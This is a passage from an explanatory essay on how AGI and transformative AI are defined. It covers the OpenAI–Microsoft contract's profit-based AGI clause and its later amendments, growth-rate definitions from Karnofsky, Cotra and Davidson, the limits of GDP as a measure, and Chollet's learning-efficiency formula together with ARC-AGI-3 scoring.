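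The phrase "ability to generate" suggests that potential profit was enough, and "total" suggests that profits from several years could be added together. But without a limit on the number of years, a system that earned $1 billion a year would qualify if it could keep earning for a century. Setting a sensible limit requires forecasting how long the system will keep earning, which is difficult when developers replace their leading models every few months. The parties would also have to decide whether later profits count for less. At a discount rate of 10% a year, five years of $20 billion profits would be worth about $76 billion, and the total would not reach $100 billion until the eighth year.

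### What profit measures besides ability

A company's profit depends on its prices, competitors, customers and costs as well as on what its product can do, so the time needed to reach the threshold can change even if the system's abilities stay the same. Suppose the $20 billion in the example comes from five billion tasks a year, which the company sells for $8 each and which cost $4 each to run. If a rival releases an equally good system and the price falls to $5, annual profit drops to $5 billion and the company needs twenty years to reach the threshold instead of five. If the lower price also doubles demand, profit is $10 billion and the company needs ten years. If there is no rival but cheaper chips halve the running cost, profit rises to $30 billion and the company needs less than three and a half years.

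Thurrott argues that the test favoured Microsoft because the high cost of running the models and the 20% of revenue that OpenAI paid Microsoft would delay any profit. In the example, the company's revenue is $40 billion a year, so a 20% share would be $8 billion and would reduce its annual profit to $12 billion. At that rate, it would need more than eight years to reach the threshold.

Spending on future systems also reduces booked profit. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was losing money at the time of the report and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Windows Central put its possible losses before then at $44 billion. By this measure, a developer would therefore look further from AGI if it spent heavily to build AGI sooner, and closer if it stopped its research and raised its prices.

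High profits are also possible without general intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. If the profit test was an extra condition, this mattered little, because the system also had to outperform people at most work. But the test could still exclude a system that outperformed people if competition kept its price low or its owner gave it away.

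The threshold makes more sense as a repayment term. It meant OpenAI could not cut Microsoft off until it had a system that could earn enough to pay its early investors everything it owed them. Thurrott objects that the companies could have written a condition about profits without calling it AGI.

### The dispute of 2025

By 2025, both companies had reason to reopen the contract. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company, which required Microsoft's consent. Microsoft stood to lose access to future models if OpenAI declared AGI, and according to Ticong, the contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI itself. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, and that observers thought OpenAI might use its power to declare AGI as leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights.

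An unpublished OpenAI research paper added to the tension. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause*, the paper set out five levels of general AI and challenged the idea that a system either is AGI or is not. OpenAI had already introduced a five-level scale in 2024, whose top level was AI that could do the work of an organisation. Fortune (2024) asked whether AGI belonged at the fourth level, where AI helps to make inventions, or beyond the fifth.

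A scale like this is useful to researchers because systems improve by degrees, but the contract required a yes-or-no answer on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. If OpenAI had published the paper and later declared AGI, Microsoft could have asked which level the system had reached and why that level counted as AGI. Microsoft could also have cited the paper as evidence that OpenAI's own researchers did not believe in a single threshold.

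OpenAI had leverage besides its power to declare AGI, and Microsoft had some too. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reported that OpenAI could lose as much as $10 billion if it did not complete its restructuring by the end of 2025. The companies announced a new agreement on October 28.

### The expert panel

Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. If the panel agreed, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's IP, and its Azure cloud service would no longer be the only one selling access to OpenAI's models for use in other companies' software. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

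However, Microsoft would keep its most important right, the licence to OpenAI's models and products, which now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI. It could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners, although until OpenAI declared AGI, any models it built for that purpose with OpenAI's IP would be subject to limits on computing power. A declaration could no longer cut Microsoft off from the technology, but it could still cost the company a great deal of money. If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year and Microsoft's share were 20%, each year's delay in verification would be worth $10 billion to Microsoft.

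The panel could reject a premature declaration of AGI, but the published terms included no way for the panel or anyone else to act if OpenAI reached AGI without declaring it. This suited Microsoft, which had no reason to object to a late declaration.

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the companies had also not disclosed the panel's members, its criteria or the definition it would apply. In a joint podcast, Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could not offer a shared definition or timeline. The article also reported that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and that Nadella had been dismissive in February about companies awarding themselves an AGI milestone.

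An independent panel removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but its members would still have had to decide which humans and which work the definition referred to, and how much supervision it allowed. If they had also had to apply the profit test, they would have needed a forecast of OpenAI's earnings, and much of the evidence for it would have come from OpenAI.

OpenAI's announcement of new funding and partners, including Amazon, in February 2026 raised the question of whether its relationship with Microsoft had changed. The two companies said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same. The statement did not quote the definition, so the public could not tell whether it still included the $100 billion test.

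### The April 2026 amendment

Two months later the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. Microsoft would also stop sharing revenue with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, which cited The Information, Microsoft had been paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure.

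The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied, and *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reached the same conclusion. This holds for the revenue share, which now ends on a set date or when payments reach a set total, and for exclusivity, which ended immediately. The announcement does not mention the research rights that were to last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, so it does not show what happened to them.

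Dates and caps set the limits that the companies had needed the AGI clause to set. Microsoft can calculate the most it will receive, and OpenAI knows when its obligations end, without either having to persuade anyone that a particular model is or is not AGI.

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Musk asked a court to apply the definition in 2024, when he sued OpenAI, arguing that it had abandoned its charitable mission. He had given it $38 million in its early years. In his original complaint, filed in a California state court, he asked for a ruling that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He cited GPT-4's high scores in professional and academic exams, and a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers called the model an early but incomplete version of an AGI system. He also argued that OpenAI's board, whose membership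 had changed after it briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, had reason to delay declaring AGI for Microsoft's benefit.

The evidence that GPT-4 was AGI was weak by the contract's standard. Exam results show what a system knows, but not whether it can do a job with little supervision. Even GPT-4o, a more recent model, lost most of its GDPval comparisons with human experts. The argument about the board is harder to dismiss. OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing power and had much to lose from a quarrel, which gave it a reason to wait, although there was also an incentive to declare AGI early.

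No court decided the question. Musk dropped the state case and refiled in federal court a few months after the original suit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). The claims tried in spring 2026 were breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment. According to The Information, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reassured jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail.

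On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Microsoft, which Musk had accused of aiding the breach, escaped liability on the same grounds, according to Tom's Hardware. The case contributed to the debate about AGI mainly by making the 2019 contract public.

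### Impact definitions as contract terms

The companies might have avoided some of this trouble by naming a test of paid work in the contract, but the outcome would have depended on the test they chose. If they had defined AGI as matching or beating professionals in more than half of GDPval's comparisons, OpenAI would have passed in December 2025 with GPT-5.2. If they had required an AI to complete more than half of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, no system would have qualified by November 2026. Both tests are reasonable attempts to measure performance at economically valuable work, yet the choice between them would have affected at least eleven months of revenue sharing. Microsoft would also have had good reason to object to GDPval, because OpenAI built it.

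Profit is easier to audit than performance at "most" work, but OpenAI largely controls its own profit. It could reach a booked-profit threshold sooner by raising prices, or later by hiring more researchers. Counting potential profit avoids that problem but requires a forecast, and each side would pay experts to produce the forecast it preferred. A forecaster who gets the date of AGI wrong loses some credibility, but Microsoft or OpenAI could have lost billions of dollars, so they would have had reason to go to court over any ambiguity that researchers tolerate in a definition.

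The clause's vagueness had some value. In 2019 nobody could have written a precise test for a technology that did not exist, and a loose clause let the companies sign a contract and work out the details later. It also gave OpenAI something to bargain with. These advantages lasted only while AGI seemed distant. As systems improved, the companies limited what a declaration of AGI could change and then made their payments independent of it.

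The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could also depend on AGI, with the condition met if OpenAI either lists its shares or reaches AGI. A stock market listing is a public event with a date, so it would let the two companies settle the condition without agreeing on what AGI is. OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether AGI had arrived when OpenAI said in September 2026 that it may have arrived or become imminent.

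## Transformative AI and definitions by economic growth

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI concerns the whole world economy rather than one company's profits. He needed the term to help decide how Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) should spend its money. Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the group judged a cause partly by how many people it could affect and how deeply. In US policy, the group had considered changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He thought AI called for a larger comparison, and chose the two events he believed had permanently changed civilisation, the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

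### Karnofsky's detailed definition

Karnofsky acknowledged that this comparison left much to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. By this definition, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions.

One description covers AI that could, without human help, do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that "ultimately becomes widely credited" as the main driver of a transition on that scale. The AI only has to be capable of working alone, and Karnofsky thought people might well work alongside it to get faster results. Because the credit comes later, nobody could apply this description with confidence when the system was finished.

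Another of Karnofsky's definitions covers AI that can, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, perform the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages. This resembles the definition in OpenAI's charter, but Karnofsky specified the year, the cost and the amount of supervision, and did not require the AI to do the work better than people. Many of the world's workers farm for low pay, so AI that could do the office work of rich countries might pass the wage threshold long before the jobs threshold.

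The last description covers surveillance, autonomous weapons or any other technology built around AI that becomes the main driver of such a transition. It adds no test to the original comparison, but it includes AI that changes who holds power without increasing production much.

Karnofsky thought anything that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but he did not claim that the two were equivalent. He did not name anyone to judge whether transformative AI had arrived, and he offered the detailed definition partly to help readers imagine how they would decide for themselves.

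He avoided "AGI" because he wanted a less restrictive term. AI might speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did and still lack many ordinary human abilities, and he thought the risks and benefits of such a system deserved attention even if they differed from those of a machine that could do everything. His forecast also depended on there being many routes to transformative AI, some of which did not require copying most of what the brain does. Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague, gave another reason in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2021). She said people kept asking whether a machine would have feelings or be able to love, and a definition based on effects let Open Philanthropy set those questions aside. She conceded that the definition was not concrete, and said that she and her colleagues used more specific pictures of the technology when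 planning strategy.

### Weaker and stronger readings

Luke Muehlhauser, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, complained in a later note that most people misunderstood the definition unless they already knew the group's work. He partly blamed talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change. He restated the standard as a transition "at least as large in magnitude as the industrial revolution", and charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history to show how large that revolution was. The change that followed it was far greater than any associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the world wars or the later industrial revolutions.

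Muehlhauser also clarified that when Open Philanthropy forecast transformative AI within a few decades, it meant that developments in AI might by then have more or less "locked in" the transformative effects, not necessarily that the full effects would have occurred. He suggested that the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although most of it came later. If AI follows the same course, it could become transformative decades before most of the evidence appears.

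Some restatements of Karnofsky's definition change it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) says he defined transformative AI as causing a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution "but occurring over a much shorter time period", though his rough definition has no condition about speed. AI that remade the economy over 150 years could meet his wording but would probably fail the Stanford version.

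By the late 2010s, consultants and governments were also calling AI "transformative" in a looser sense. In response, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) divided the term into levels in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. All of the levels require "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Abolishing electricity, for example, would now kill many people, because hospitals and trade depend on it. The levels differ in how many parts of life the change affects and how extreme it is.

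| Level | Extent of the change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | As broad, and extreme enough to radically change measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

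Karnofsky's transformative AI is therefore "radically transformative" in this scheme, where "transformative AI" alone means something much weaker. A forecaster who predicts transformative AI by 2030 could mean a change on the scale of electricity or one on the scale of the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also define every level by *potential* impact, because nobody can be certain beforehand what a technology will do. They suggest that wider use of the surveillance technology of their time could have been enough to reach the lowest level.

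They point out a weakness in the historical comparison for the highest level, which is that no single technology clearly caused the industrial revolution. Steam power is the obvious candidate, but historians disagree about how much it contributed, and clusters of inventions seem to have worked together with other changes in society. "AI" may itself be such a cluster, including language systems, computer vision and robotics. Even so, if AI, cheap solar power and new medicines arrived together, people could disagree for decades about whether AI had precipitated the transition.

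### From a historical comparison to a growth rate

"Comparable to the industrial revolution" can also refer to different quantities. By one estimate, the world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840, and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. If the comparison is based on the amount of growth, computers may already have helped bring about a larger transition than the industrial revolution.

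If the test is instead a change in the *rate* of growth, the computer age does not qualify. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses long-run estimates in which the annual growth of the world economy first exceeded 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Output per person in the most advanced economies has since grown at a fairly steady 2% a year, and the arrival of computers did not speed it up. Another tenfold increase, like the one between 1400 and 1900, would take growth from 3% to 30%.

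Cotra's numerical definition is close to this. She told Filan that transformative AI "makes growth go 10x faster", so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. The doubling time follows from the growth rate. An economy that grows by a fraction *g* each year is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its original size after *t* years. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives

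*t* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 3% growth, for instance, *t* = 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size of the economy after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.8 times |
| 5% | 14.2 years | 2.7 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 6.7 times |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 38 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 190 times |

Small differences in how the threshold is worded matter at these growth rates. Doubling every two and a half years means growing 32% a year, but Davidson gives Cotra's threshold as roughly 20–30%. Over two decades, an economy growing 20% a year becomes 38 times as large, while one that doubles every two and a half years becomes 256 times as large. Davidson uses a separate term, "explosive growth", for anything above 30%.

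"Ten times faster" also needs a fixed baseline. If early AI systems raised growth from 3% to 6%, a later system would have to raise it to 60% to make it ten times faster. Cotra avoided this problem by considering what a model would do if introduced into the world as it was when she was writing.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft proposed a lower number in 2025, when Patel asked him about future revenue from AI in the podcast episode *Satya Nadella*. He answered that anyone who compares AI to the industrial revolution should first look for comparable growth. The real benchmark, he said, was "the world growing at 10%", not a company's own claim to have reached an AGI milestone. He also mentioned 7%, and 5% for rich countries after inflation, so he was probably not proposing an exact threshold. The original industrial revolution did not produce 10% growth either, since output that triples in 80 years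 grows by only 1.4% a year.

Nadella's benchmark is about a third of Cotra's, but growth at that rate would still be extraordinary. Patel put the world economy at about $100 trillion, so 10% growth would add $10 trillion in the first year. The benchmark also measures realised impact. Nadella said that the main winners would be the industries that used AI, and that technology companies should judge themselves by whether productivity in the wider economy rose.

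### Why AI might change the growth rate

A very useful invention can fail both tests. Suppose AI makes the world 30% more productive and firms adopt it evenly over ten years. Growth rises from 3% to about 5.7% for the decade, then returns to 3%. The world is permanently 30% richer than it would have been, but growth never comes near 10%.

*Could AI accelerate economic growth?* describes this as the usual pattern for new technologies and accepts it as the right way to think about systems like GPT-4. It quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubts that any single new technology will raise growth by even one percentage point a year. As evidence, he notes that electricity took decades to make a large difference. Growth did not accelerate after the computer or the internet either.

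Davidson's argument for an exception rests on a feedback loop. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth gradually accelerated. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. Electricity could not restart it because it did not generate new ideas. If AI could replace human labour in both production and research, however, higher output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, and the loop would start again.

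The argument depends on how completely AI replaces people. If a few essential tasks still need human workers, they may limit the whole economy. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models of AI's possible effects on growth, which range from a moderate acceleration to output that approaches infinity in finite time. Nobody takes the infinity literally, since energy and materials would run out first, but it shows how strongly the result depends on the assumption about labour. Davidson considers explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain, and also thinks growth could stagnate.

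The growth definition is therefore much stricter than it may appear. AI could keep growth at 30% only if it set off something like Davidson's loop or raised output repeatedly by other means, so software that merely helps most workers would not meet the definition.

### If people used it wherever it was profitable

For the tenfold acceleration, Cotra's draft report on AI timelines also assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. The definition therefore concerns potential impact, even though it is stated as a growth rate.

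The condition removes the effect of slow adoption. Suppose a company releases software that would raise world growth to 30% if every firm that could profit from it used it, but legal limits and slow reorganisation hold recorded growth to 4%. The software is transformative by Cotra's definition from the day of its release, but Nadella's benchmark is far from being met. This suits Cotra's purpose, which was to estimate when developers could afford the computing power to train such a system, because a forecast of computing costs does not show how quickly organisations will adopt it.

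However, nobody can observe whether a system has met the definition, because national accounts record what happened and the definition concerns a world in which adoption was complete. An economist would have to model that world, and the answer would depend on the model. Caplan and Davidson could look at the same software and the same statistics and still disagree about whether the software would make growth ten times faster.

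"Profitable" is also ambiguous. If a law requires a human pharmacist to check every prescription, an AI pharmacist is unprofitable because the employer has to pay for both. One economist might treat the law as one of the conditions that determine profit, while another might treat it as an obstacle to adoption, which should be ignored under the definition. Chips raise a similar difficulty because using software everywhere may require far more of them than exist, and competition for them would raise the cost until many uses were no longer profitable.

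As a more concrete guide, Cotra told Filan that a "virtual human", able to do what a remote worker does about as well, as cheaply and as quickly, would be enough to transform the economy. She thought it was probably more than enough, since a transformative system could have gaps in some areas and exceed people in others. Tests of remote work are therefore indirect evidence about whether AI meets her definition. The Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's tests indicate that no system had become a full substitute for a remote worker by November 2026. That result doesn't settle whether an existing system could already make growth ten times faster, because Cotra's definition doesn't require a full substitute.

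According to the summary of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), Cotra's forecast moved earlier partly because she had adopted a lower bar for transformative AI. A lower bar brings the expected date forward even if the technology improves as fast as before, so readers comparing the two forecasts have to separate the change in definition from the change in evidence.

### How GDP could miss a transformation

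Even complete adoption might not show up clearly in the growth figures. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces. To compare output across years, statisticians use prices to weight different products, such as wheat and haircuts, against each other. Those prices also tend to change greatly when a technology transforms an industry.

In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), John Wentworth illustrates the problem with an economy that makes only apples and brass. In the first year, it produces three units of each, at $1 a unit. Then someone discovers a much better way to make brass. The price of brass falls to $0.10 and production rises to 15 units, while the price and production of apples stay the same.

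| | Output in year 0 | Output in year 1 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At year 0 prices | $6.00 | $18.00 | 3 times |
| At year 1 prices | $3.30 | $4.50 | 1.36 times |

Both calculations use the same apples and brass, but at the new prices brass is so cheap that a fivefold increase in its production counts for little. Wentworth concludes that GDP at recent prices mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed *least*. Official figures show US output growing about sixfold since 1960, though he thinks somebody in 1960 would have valued a laptop with an internet connection at more than a hundred times an average annual income. He expects that after a large jump in AI, whatever AI had not made cheap would similarly dominate the statistics, and growth could look smooth.

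Official statisticians have partly dealt with this. According to comments on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, the United States and many other countries now use chain-weighting, which compares each year only with the one before and links the results, so the weights keep up with prices. The American formula takes the geometric mean of growth at old prices and growth at new prices. For apples and brass, that is √(3 × 1.36), or about 2.02. Brass no longer disappears from the total, but the result is still well short of the threefold growth at the original prices.

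A deeper objection in the comments is that weighting by price is reasonable, because over a short period prices roughly reflect how much people value a little more of each good. A transistor that helped to plan flights to the Moon in 1960 did more important work than the billionth transistor in a phone does now. If the extra brass is of little use to anyone, GDP should give it little weight. Wentworth largely accepts this as a point about human welfare, but his concern is whether a smooth GDP curve is evidence of smooth technological progress. His argument holds up better on that question, because an industry can change completely while its share of spending shrinks.

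New goods create a further problem, which Philip Trammell, the co-author of the review of growth models, has illustrated with a hypothetical economy. With chain-weighting, the growth of GDP is the average growth of all goods, each weighted by its share of spending:

growth of GDP = *s*₁*g*₁ + *s*₂*g*₂ + …

where *s* is a good's share of spending and *g* the growth in its quantity. At first there is only one good, and its output rises by 2% a year. Then a technological advance automates all production and also makes a second good possible. Eventually the output of the old good doubles every year, but people like the new one so much that they spend $66 of every $67 on it, and its output has stopped growing. GDP growth is then (1/67) × 100% + (66/67) × 0%, or about 1.5%. That is lower than before automation, though everyone is much better off. If nobody had invented the new good, statisticians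 would have recorded growth of 100%.

The example shows that slow growth is possible after full automation, but gives little evidence of how likely it is. Trammell does not consider it a strong reason to expect slow growth. GDP in the example grows by 30% a year for 14 years before it slows down, so anyone watching the figures would have noticed the transformation at the start. The problem is more serious when measurement begins late or an advance delivers its benefits all at once. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a pill that gives people 30 more years of health. If the pill starts out expensive and slowly becomes cheaper, GDP rises as sales grow, but if a company sells it for almost nothing from the first day, it adds little to GDP and may even reduce it as hospitals lose patients.

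Measuring output at old prices would not solve the problem. Suppose engineers found a way to make caviar for almost nothing and built cars that ran on it. Output at last year's prices would soar, because every tank of fuel would be valued at the old price of caviar, but daily life would look much the same.

Even when GDP measures production accurately, it can miss other kinds of transformation. If a government used AI surveillance to make its rule permanent, the world could change profoundly while growth stayed at 1% a year. Karnofsky's open-ended description would cover that case, unlike Cotra's numerical threshold. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raises a related objection, that the decisive events might be over before GDP responded.

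### Growth in 2025 and 2026

These measurement problems would matter most if AI had already transformed production, but the official growth figures for 2025 look ordinary. In January 2026, the International Monetary Fund estimated that the world economy had grown by 3.3% in 2025 and forecast the same rate for 2026. At that rate, the economy doubles in about 21 years. The growth rate would have to triple to reach Nadella's benchmark and rise about ninefold to reach 30%.

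Growth also did not accelerate in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. The first official estimate of US growth for 2025 was 2.2%, down from 2.8% in 2024. The usual figure of about 2% for growth in rich countries is already adjusted for inflation, although Nadella described that growth as zero after inflation.

Productivity, the output per hour of work, is a better measure for detecting an early effect because it excludes growth that comes from people working more. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics initially reported that productivity in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, which is how much it would rise in a year if that quarter's growth continued. Productivity was 1.9% higher than in the same quarter of 2024, close to the average yearly rise since the Second World War. Quarterly figures often swing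 this much, so a single strong one is weak evidence of an effect from AI.

None of this is strong evidence against *potential* impact. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that widely useful technologies often raise productivity only after firms have developed other innovations to go with them, and that many economists already thought AI was going through this delay when the paper was written. Spending on AI can also make GDP overstate AI's impact, because national accounts treat a new data centre as investment, so building one adds to GDP before its computers have made any worker more productive.

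## Learning efficiency as the rival criterion

Every economic definition of advanced AI depends partly on things outside the system, such as prices, laws and how quickly firms adopt it. Chollet's 2019 definition treats intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks, which leaves out these external factors.

### The formula

For a single task, Chollet's formula simplifies to

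intelligence = (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

The full version weights each task by its value, averages over the possible courses of training, and then averages over a chosen range of tasks. A system that learns a task only some of the time therefore scores lower than one that learns it reliably.

*Skill* is how well the system performs after training, in situations that may differ from those it practised. Chollet recommends comparing systems at the same level of skill, such as a human expert's, because their efficiency is hard to compare if one is far more skilled than the other.

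*Generalisation difficulty* is how much the test requires beyond what worked in training. Suppose a system must label numbers "true" or "false" after training on two examples, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The simplest rule that fits is "true if the number is above zero". That rule fails if the test includes −0.1 and the correct label is "true". A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. When the simplest rule from training still works on the test, the generalisation difficulty is zero, and the system gets no credit for the task, however well it performs.

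*Priors* are the relevant information a system has before training, and *experience* is the relevant new information it receives during training. Irrelevant knowledge and noisy data barely count against a system, and repetition counts against it only if it failed to absorb the information the first time.

Chollet expresses priors and experience as fractions of the length of the shortest computer program that performs the task well enough, so that he can add them together. If a system already contains a tenth of the information in that program, its priors are 0.1.

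Suppose the shortest program that can sort 90% of the parcels correctly at a new depot is 1,000 bits long, and Systems A and B both learn to sort that well. Each starts with 100 of the bits and gets another 400 from the training examples, so it must work out the remaining 500 itself. System A absorbs the examples in one pass, while System B needs eleven passes, so System B's experience adds up to 4,400 bits. If every parcel task has a value of 1, System A scores (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.9, and System B scores (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 4.4) = 0.1.

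| | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| System B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| System C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

System C's developers studied the depot and wrote 800 of the bits into it by hand, so it needs only 100 from training and has only 100 to work out itself. It sorts parcels as well as System A with less training, but it scores as low as System B because its developers supplied most of the bits.

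Nobody can calculate these numbers exactly for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. Somebody also has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one matters. Chollet accepts this and thinks the tasks should be ones that matter to people. He does not believe in a universal intelligence that could handle any problem, and he argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they are worse at finding the longest route than a computer following one of the simplest possible rules. General intelligence is therefore a matter of degree in his scheme, and "human-level" means as efficient as a person across the range of things people can learn.

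The formula also leaves out computing power, time and energy. Chollet lists them as possible additions for particular purposes, but considers information efficiency the most useful thing for researchers to measure.

### Buying skill with data

To illustrate his claim that developers can "buy" skill, Chollet describes a simple program that stores a list of situations, each paired with a good action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar one on the list and copies the action. If the task is a video game, the developers can generate as many situations as they like, and with a long enough list the program will play well. But it still cannot handle a situation unlike those on the list. Adding data improves its skill but not its ability to generalise, which is fixed by how it measures similarity.

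His real example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players in a version limited to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

The argument is strongest for tasks where data is cheap to produce. Chollet himself cites a finding that 30 million examples were not enough to teach one kind of system to drive a car, so a developer cannot always afford enough data to produce a skill.

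Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to be hard to practise for. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have at birth or acquire very early. This includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that some things act on purpose, and that small quantities can be counted and compared. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

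Developers seem to have used extensive training to produce skill at these puzzles too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, runs the tests and describes the method in a technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat the process millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids of plain numbers and referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses these colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that the model's training data included ARC material, but not how much that material contributed to its score.

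### ARC Prize's objection to economic definitions

ARC Prize's website once labelled the definition of AGI based on automating the majority of economically valuable work "consensus but wrong". ARC Prize instead defined AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve open-ended problems, and labelled that definition correct.

The foundation later softened this. On another version of the site, ARC Prize still called the economic definition the consensus, but described it as "a useful goal" and "an incorrect measure of intelligence". ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* keeps both phrases but calls the definition "one popular definition" rather than the consensus. It now defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans, without mentioning open-ended problems.

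The paper's reason is Chollet's argument that a system can become skilled at a task through large amounts of training data rather than efficient learning. This applies to jobs as well as games, since a company might automate most jobs by collecting enough examples of each.

In its softer wording, ARC Prize's objection works only against people who treat economic performance as evidence of general intelligence. OpenAI's charter does not present its definition as a measure of intelligence, and a government preparing for unemployment does not need such a measure.

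ARC Prize is also more confident than Chollet was in 2019. He wrote that many definitions of intelligence might be valid and that he was offering one researchers could use, not the "one true" definition. The foundation now describes ARC-AGI as the only AI benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a position between the two. One speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one sign of it.

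### How ARC-AGI-3 counts learning

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the aim of the game by acting, then use that knowledge to get through a series of increasingly difficult levels.

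The designers tried to make each game new to everyone by avoiding letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing video games. They also borrowed an idea from Chollet's formula to check that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

The test measures efficiency by counting actions. An action is a move that affects the game, so reasoning and the use of software tools between moves do not count. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the score for each completed level is

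level score = (the smaller of 1.15 and *h*/*a*)²

where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the AI took. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops an attempt at five times the human figure. The upper limit of 1.15 prevents a lucky shortcut on one level from distorting the result. Squaring it gives a maximum of 132%, although the report's own description of the rule puts the maximum at 115%.

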